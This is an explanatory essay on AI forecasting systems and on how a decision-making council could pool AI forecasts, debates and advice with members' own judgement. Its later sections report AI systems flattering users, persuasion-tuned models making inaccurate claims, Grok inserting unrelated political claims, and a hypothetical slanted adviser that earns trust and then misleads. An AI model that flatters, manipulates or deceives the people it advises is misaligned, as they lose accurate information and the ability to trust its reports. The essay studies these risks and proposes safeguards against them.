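
A council of nine that can't recruit hundreds of volunteers or a crowd of traders can still get a forecast from an AI system within minutes. By the end of 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers know much less about how accurate these systems are on questions like the flood wall, where the answer depends on what the council does and may not be known for decades.

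The leading AI forecasting systems typically search for recent news, collect several forecasts from one or more language models, and pool them. Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Software generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the "market questions", come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

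Superforecasters answered a single round in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions it compares each forecaster with the market. Let $B_f$ be the forecaster's average Brier score, $B_m$ the market's score on the same questions, and $C$ the market's average over the whole pool of questions. The published score is

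$$100\left(1-\sqrt{B_f-B_m+C}\right).$$

On the unadjusted version of this scale, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always said 50% would score 50. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates scores for August 2026, when $C$ was 0.077. The superforecasters' median forecast had beaten the market by 0.017, for a score of 75.6, and a system from the company Cassi AI had beaten it by 0.022, scoring 76.6.

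By July, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the overall ranking, a test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave $p=0.41$, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions.

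The strongest criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects mainly that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating contribute much to their accuracy. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

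### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI "bots" during the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then selects the ten bots that did best on the other questions and pools the forecasts within each group of ten, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

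The head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. If the bots gave a probability of $p_b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $p_h$, the bots score

$$100\ln\frac{p_b}{p_h}.$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average for every season. The last column below shows each average as a probability, for a case where the professionals gave the right answer 60%.

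| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The professionals' 0.26-point lead in the summer was not statistically significant ($p=0.935$), though the teams may still differ. That lead and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be up to about 6 points in either direction. A gap of 20 points, as in mid-2025, would be very hard to reconcile with the summer's results.

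Individual professionals still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones, though the samples were too small to rely on.

Bots have done well in open competition too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. (De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.)

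### When the group already has a price

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and many seem to use it heavily. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers on GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

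Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would be significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone ($p=0.004$ and $p=0.017$). Dominus says the comparison is with the price entrants were shown, but the test uses the later, more accurate price from the day forecasts were due. Even against the price they were shown, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying it.

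Suppose the council needs to borrow for the wall and wants to know whether interest rates will fall by March. A busy market already provides a probability, and using an AI forecast instead would probably be less accurate unless the system was one of the very best. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecasting Federal Reserve decisions matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Averaging such a forecast with the market price adds little, because the forecast is already based mostly on that price. A less accurate system could be more useful if it worked from separate evidence.

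Nobody is trading on the town's river, so AI forecasters there need to forecast well without a market price rather than beat one. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the search tools of the leading systems, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. On their own, these models therefore showed almost no skill at market questions. Metaculus's results are better evidence that a full forecasting system can do well without copying, though its bots can also look for prices elsewhere.

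### Conditional and long-range questions

The council mainly wants answers to conditional questions: what will happen if it builds the wall, and what will happen if it doesn't. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts at the institute thought the systems were improving gradually but were still behind top superforecasters. The experts were preparing a new benchmark.

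Nobody can score a forecast about the option that a council rejected, so the institute is also using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times. They can then measure the decision's effect and compare it with an AI system's forecast. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to forecasts about rivers.

A simpler problem is that AI systems usually answer each question separately, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions between the answers as the norm. A system might put the chance of a flood at 20% if the council builds a wall, 40% if it doesn't, and 45% overall. At least one of these figures is wrong, because the overall chance has to lie between the other two.

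*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such contradictions by the amount a gambler could be certain to win by betting against a model's forecasts. Recent models varied considerably on this measure. In tests with one model on share prices, asking about related events together seemed to make the forecasts more coherent. The council could therefore ask for all three flood probabilities at once and check that they are consistent. It can do this without waiting for a flood, though coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

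There is hardly any evidence about long-range forecasts. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved are the shortest-range ones, and Metaculus's seasons last only a few months. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

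### Panels that make the same mistakes

In Metaculus's tournaments, small teams of the best bots forecast better than large ones, so the council could lose accuracy by collecting as many AI forecasts as it can, even though they are cheap. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals when pooled together, while all 274 bots pooled together scored −12.08. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and somewhat better than the top bot alone. Accuracy fell as the team grew beyond ten, and levelled off at around fifty. Weaker forecasters pull the pool away from the better ones, which is also why small elite teams of people beat much larger crowds.

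Combining AI forecasters, even good ones, helps less than combining people, because the AIs tend to make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The formula for the effective number of independent estimates gives about 1.2 for the three models and only 1.3 for an unlimited number of similar ones.

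However, this overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If three perfect forecasters all gave 30% to events that happen 30% of the time, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because each outcome would give all three the same error. The human figure may not be comparable either. Still, the models clearly shared some mistakes, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models are also old and may have seen some of the answers in training, though removing the most suspicious questions left the correlation at 0.78.

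Better models may not fix this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than three hundred language models in which the larger and more accurate models had the most correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

So a panel needs models that are different from one another as well as good. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination took two forecasts from a small model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but excluding it lowered the panel's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because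 each could largely replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so a different mix might do best on other questions. A council would do better to follow the general principle than to copy the exact mix.

### Debate or vote

A group could also have AI agents debate before pooling their answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with simple voting on seven benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Each panel had five copies of the same small model. The agents either voted on their initial answers or spent several rounds seeing other agents' answers and revising their own before voting.

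| Model | One agent | Best debate format | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Most of the benefit of having a panel came from voting, and longer debates generally did worse than short ones.

Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model of debate, talking leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Picture the agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball at random to decide what to say, and after each round adds one ball for every answer it hears. Suppose all five agents start with ten balls, seven of them for the right answer, and each hears all five answers, including its own. On average 3.5 of those answers are right, so the expected share of right balls is

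$$\frac{7+3.5}{10+5}=0.7,$$

exactly what it was before. The same holds in every later round. One debate may drift towards the truth and another away from it, but the average stays put. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Debate can make a panel's majority vote less accurate without making any individual agent less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they debate until they all agree, and each is still right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time.

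The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing reasons. A right answer with a proof adds one ball to the urn, the same as a wrong answer with a bad argument. People who discussed the Linda puzzle did weigh reasons, which is why the correct answer spread through the group. The theorem is closer to experiments in which people saw only each other's numbers. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, so these small models probably weren't very good at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

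With Qwen, voting's higher average came entirely from the two sets of mathematics problems. On the other five benchmarks, the best debate format averaged 1.3 points more than voting. With Llama, voting stayed ahead on those five by about the same amount.

### Tests with stronger models

Larger models have produced mixed results. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on 264 questions about whether a Japanese statute supports a legal claim. Three agents built on the same model, each with a different expert role, either debated and then voted or debated until they agreed. The study compared both methods with a majority vote among three separate answers from one model.

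| Model | Separate answers, then vote | Debate, then vote | Debate until agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Debate hurt the weakest model, helped the two in the middle, and didn't help the strongest. In a test with Qwen3-8B, adding agents improved accuracy slightly and adding rounds reduced it, as agents began to confirm each other's mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because Nguyen and colleagues set the models to vary their answers very little, and a vote can correct little when all three answers are nearly identical.

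Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on ten benchmarks, using the larger GPT-4.1 and giving both the same tools. At most one of six ways of organising a team beat a single agent, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower than the single agent. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested the much newer GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the two differed significantly in score in only one of four comparisons. Those teams were dividing up programming work, so the result is weak evidence about debates over a single question.

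In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), the most relevant test for forecasting, models saw each other's forecasts once and could then revise their own. This improved their logarithmic score by about 4% when the group contained different models, but not when it contained copies of one model. The gain was statistically significant only when every model had the same information, which is odd if discussion is meant to share evidence. The paper suggests that the extra information may not have been useful. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites another experiment in which giving each agent different evidence prevented herding.

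### When to overrule the majority

A panel's majority can be wrong when one of its members is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 benchmark questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. He, Qiao and colleagues blame correlated errors, but three independent models that were each right about 75% of the time would produce the same figure on two-option questions.

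They then looked for a way to tell when dissenting agents were right. When GPT-4o read the debates and acted as judge, it overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, lowering overall accuracy by 1.4 points. A small statistical classifier made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, raising accuracy by 1.7 points. It relied mainly on how the agents behaved, such as how often they endorsed each other's reasoning, and it worked best on mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right. But He and colleagues tuned it separately for each benchmark, on the same questions they used to score it. With one setting for all the benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

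Disagreement within a single model's answers is also informative. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) asked one very small model each question 128 times and sorted the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group's vote counted for more if its eight answers agreed, and the rest of its weight went to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, and all of the gain came from measuring agreement within groups. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because its stated confidence was slightly higher when it was wrong.

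## How should a human group use an AI adviser?

Suppose nine council members decide a question by majority vote, and each has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 90% of the time. Now suppose they consult an AI adviser, which gives the group forecasts or arguments but doesn't make the decision. The adviser is right 80% of the time. If every member follows it, each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the group's falls from about 90% to 80%, because the majority is now right only when the adviser is.

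The council does better if it counts the adviser as a tenth voter. Log-odds weights make the adviser's vote worth about 1.6 members, which is enough to overturn a 5–4 vote but not a 6–3 one. At least six members are right 73.0% of the time, and they split 5–4 one way or the other 24.5% of the time, so the group is right with probability

$$0.730+0.245\times 0.8\approx 0.926.$$

This figure of about 93% assumes that the members want the same thing, vote before they hear the advice, and know how accurate the adviser is. It also assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of theirs, which is the assumption least likely to hold. The majority in a 5–4 split is right 70% of the time, so the adviser helps only if it is right more often than that in 5–4 splits. An adviser that learned about the river from the same parish records as the members might be right 80% of the time overall but only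 60% of the time in those splits. The group would then be right 88% of the time, less often than without the adviser.

Members will probably follow the adviser only some of the time. The table shows what happens if each member who disagrees with the adviser sometimes switches to its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

| How often a member switches after disagreeing | Each member right | Majority right |
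|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 90% |
| 25% of the time | 73% | 89% |
| 50% of the time | 75% | 83% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

### How much people rely on advice

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how often people switch to an AI adviser's answer. In the main part of their experiment, 260 people made 50 predictions each, such as whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. When people had one adviser and disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 54% of the time on income, 43% on whether someone would want a second date, and 33% on whether a defendant would reoffend. At those rates, the council in the table would be right between 82% and 87% of the time.

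They were also poor at telling good advice from bad. On the income questions, people who disagreed with the adviser switched about 59% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% when it was wrong.

People answered more accurately with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, and five advisers did no better than three. The advisers had much more influence when they agreed. People who had started with the right answer about someone's income kept it 60% of the time when two of the three advisers agreed on a wrong answer and the third dissented, but only 21% of the time when all three agreed on it. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

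Nobody pooled these people's answers, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens to a group. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021) used experimental data to simulate groups, and found that those whose members had AI advice were far less effective than those without it. The paper suggests giving each person different advice to preserve some of the differences between them.

Several studies suggest that people should make their own judgement before seeing an AI system's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes evidence that people decide better in this order, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites the same research as showing that it reduces over-reliance. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and other people's reviews before rating a product. The summary influenced their ratings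 more when they saw it first, but the order did not change the influence of the human reviews.

However, people who answer before seeing the AI's advice are still influenced by it, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who had already made an assessment gave the AI system's figure about half the weight in their revised one, and seemed to rely on it more under time pressure. Half is far too much if everyone in a group consults the same system. Suppose nine members and an adviser make equally good, independent estimates of a flood's height. The most accurate average would give the adviser's estimate a tenth of the weight. If each member moves halfway towards that estimate, it gets half the weight in the group's average, and the variance of the group's error is two and a half times what it would have been without any advice.

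The council can avoid this by counting the votes or estimates that members wrote down before seeing the advice, and adding the adviser's answer separately. Members can still read and discuss the advice, but a clerk should keep their first answers.

### Does flattery drive people apart?

AI systems tend to agree with their users, which might push group members who start on opposite sides further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

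Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart. Users seem to discount the flattery and learn from the rest, since their accuracy on questions with correct answers improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

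This is mildly good news for a council whose members have conflicting interests. It is more worrying for a council trying to pool nine separate clues, because each member may become more accurate while the group loses some of the variety that makes its vote reliable. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test whether a majority of their participants became more accurate.

### AI facilitators and hidden facts

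An AI system can also help run a discussion without knowing anything about the answer. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with a hidden profile, a task in which groups often fail to pool what their members know. Groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. In 70 of the 281 groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, called on quiet members and kept track of the pros and cons.

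Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, against 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 63% of the GPT-4o groups, the facts that members had mentioned favoured the best city, but many of those groups still chose another.

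Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and intervened when it rated doing so as useful enough, by summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member to speak, or arguing against an early favourite. All three members picked the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups and 32.6% of the others. Messages to the whole group and private messages to each member worked equally well, though participants preferred the public ones.

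Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 for groups with a public AI facilitator. Groups whose facilitator sent private messages mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than groups without help. Dissent was one of three kinds of intervention the facilitator could use, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. Some of the improvement in how often groups chose correctly may also reflect more agreement rather than better information, since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate.

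Córdova and colleagues gave the three members evidence for three different candidates, so they had something to argue about from the start, whereas all five members in the earlier experiment began with the same wrong favourite. A council that already agrees for a bad reason may therefore be the hardest to help. Such a council could ask the facilitator to argue for the other option before the first vote, but neither experiment tested that.

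### Forecaster, mediator and delegate

A council can score an adviser that gives probabilities, which is a great advantage over one that gives arguments. Suppose the adviser has answered 64 yes-or-no questions and was right on 80% of them. That is two standard errors above a typical member's 70%, so it is reasonable evidence that the adviser is better than a typical member. A council could collect such a record within a year or two by asking about rainfall, river levels, building costs and late deliveries. Forecasts are cheap enough for this. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports paying $8 for one that took five minutes.

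An AI mediator is harder to score. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how much each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements, which incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

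That is a modest preference, and popularity is a weak test of a decision. A vague statement can please everyone by leaving out what they disagree about. The method could also produce spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob, the farmers on opposite banks, would both endorse a statement in favour of the relief channel because each believes the channel will flood the other's land. A mediator should ask members for their probabilities and their values separately before it drafts a statement.

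Later work questions the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never thought deliberation should have that aim. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the developers consider how such systems would handle a trade-off Fishkin identified between wide participation, serious discussion and an equal say. An alternative is Pol.is, an online tool that asks people to vote on each other's statements and then maps the groups that disagree. A council that is about to vote anyway may find a clear map of the disagreement more useful than an agreed paragraph.

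*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even when a mediator can process thousands of opinions, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper therefore proposes AI delegates that deliberate for them, which raises the question of how faithfully a delegate represents the person it speaks for.

Even if each delegate usually votes as its member would, the group can get the wrong result in a close vote. Suppose each of nine delegates has a 90% chance of matching its member's vote, independently of the others. If the members would have split 6–3, the delegates reach the same result 91% of the time, but if the members would have split 5–4, they do so only 71% of the time. Delegates built on the same model may also err in the same direction. If every supporter's delegate votes correctly but each opponent's delegate has a 10% chance of wrongly backing the wall, a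 wall that five of the nine members oppose passes 41% of the time.

A delegate that takes part in a discussion also needs the reasons for its member's view. If the others produce evidence that a flood is likely, the delegate should change sides if its member doubted the danger, but not if its member lives on the hill and wouldn't be flooded. A record of past votes won't show which reason a member had. Members should at least be able to see how their delegate will vote, and overrule it, before the council counts a close vote.

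### Advisers with an interest in the answer

So far the adviser has made only honest mistakes, but the builder who wants the contract might supply it, its developer might favour some policies, or its training might have given it aims that nobody intended. Meirowitz's result about misreporting applies to such an adviser as it does to Mr Smith. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A slight slant in an answer about flood walls would be much harder to notice.

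*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far conversations with language models moved people's political opinions. In its trials, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The most effective instruction was to argue with facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point. In one of the studies, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

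The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The models persuaded people by making many claims. Making false ones doesn't seem to have helped, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion.

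A study of voters in *Nature* found a similar problem. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the inaccuracies were uneven even when researchers told the models to be truthful. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* adds that the persuasive effects were strongest on people who had opposed the candidate, and in conversations about policy rather than personality.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than every human group they tested, across 18,978 conversations in four experiments. It moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Eight hours of coaching against the AI didn't significantly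 improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and to messages of about 50 words, instead of nearly 300, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Everyone in these trials had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested ordinary chatbot use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to argue, since 40% of the people using it never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

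This is reassuring about elections but less so about the council, which would raise the subject itself. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to the council's situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot and instructed some of the chatbots to present it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Suppose each council member is as likely to oppose the wall as to support it, and attitudes are normally distributed. A shift of that initial size would raise each member's chance of supporting the wall from 50% to 57%. Because the same shift would affect all nine members, the wall's chance of passing would rise from 50% to 66%.

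### Safeguards

A good record on resolved questions shows that an adviser is skilful, but not that it is impartial. An adviser with an interest in the wall could answer 64 questions about rainfall honestly and then mislead the council on a question that affects the decision about it. The council can make this harder by asking narrow questions that don't reveal what depends on them, such as the chance that the river will pass 4 metres at a named gauge, and by mixing them with questions it can score soon.

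Consulting several models helps because one slanted report can't outvote two honest ones, which is why Meirowitz wanted three witnesses to each fact. The models should come from different companies and use different sources, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. If all three simply repeat one shared judgement half the time, a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time.

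Independent advisers will often disagree, and the council shouldn't treat this as a sign of a problem. Three such advisers disagree 48% of the time, although their majority is right 90% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show how this changes with panel size. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. They also show that if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to show a split of this kind than to have a correct majority. A council that trusts only near-unanimous panels would therefore reject a lot of good advice.

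Visible reasons let members check an argument, but they don't protect against selective evidence. David Rand, a senior author of two of the persuasion studies, told AIhub, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The council should ask for everything the adviser searched, as it would ask the builder, and have a second system look for what the first left out. It could also limit the length of the adviser's answers. The experiment with 50-word messages suggests this would remove much of an AI system's persuasive advantage, though the experiment tested conversations with individuals rather than written advice to a group.

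The members should also decide what they want before they consult the adviser, and ask it only for the probability of each result. Alexander suggests something similar for elections. An AI system would describe what the country might look like under each candidate, and the voter would judge which future is better.

### Should AI decide more?

Some people would give AI systems more than a weighted vote. AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions, and they answer in minutes. Alexander expects well-run institutions to hand over some of their strategic thinking to AI, and hopes the public will gradually learn to rely on AI judgement as it repeatedly proves right. Human involvement can also make results worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than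 either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of forecasts of near-term superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Even if they are right, AI could still forecast far better than the members of a council of amateurs.

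Weaker judges can improve on a stronger one if they have separate evidence. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time and each of nine members is right 70% of the time. The adviser's vote should then count as much as about 3.5 members' votes, so it prevails unless at least seven members oppose it. With this weighting, the combined vote is right 97% of the time, which cuts the adviser's errors by more than a third. People who revise their answers after reading advice don't combine it with their own evidence this well, which may be why so many partnerships in the review had disappointing results. The gain also disappears if members see that the adviser is usually right and stop talking to engineers and reading old records.

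The flood wall is also a poor candidate for delegation, because it depends on conditional forecasts over decades, where AI systems have hardly any record. Alexander faced this difficulty when two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty Alexander supports, between the United States and China to slow down AI. Alexander decided that the question was too unusual for them, and admitted that this looked bad after complaining that other people wouldn't trust such forecasts enough. A council can guard against the temptation to dismiss unwelcome forecasts by writing down in advance which kinds of question the adviser's record justifies giving it a vote on, and how large a vote.
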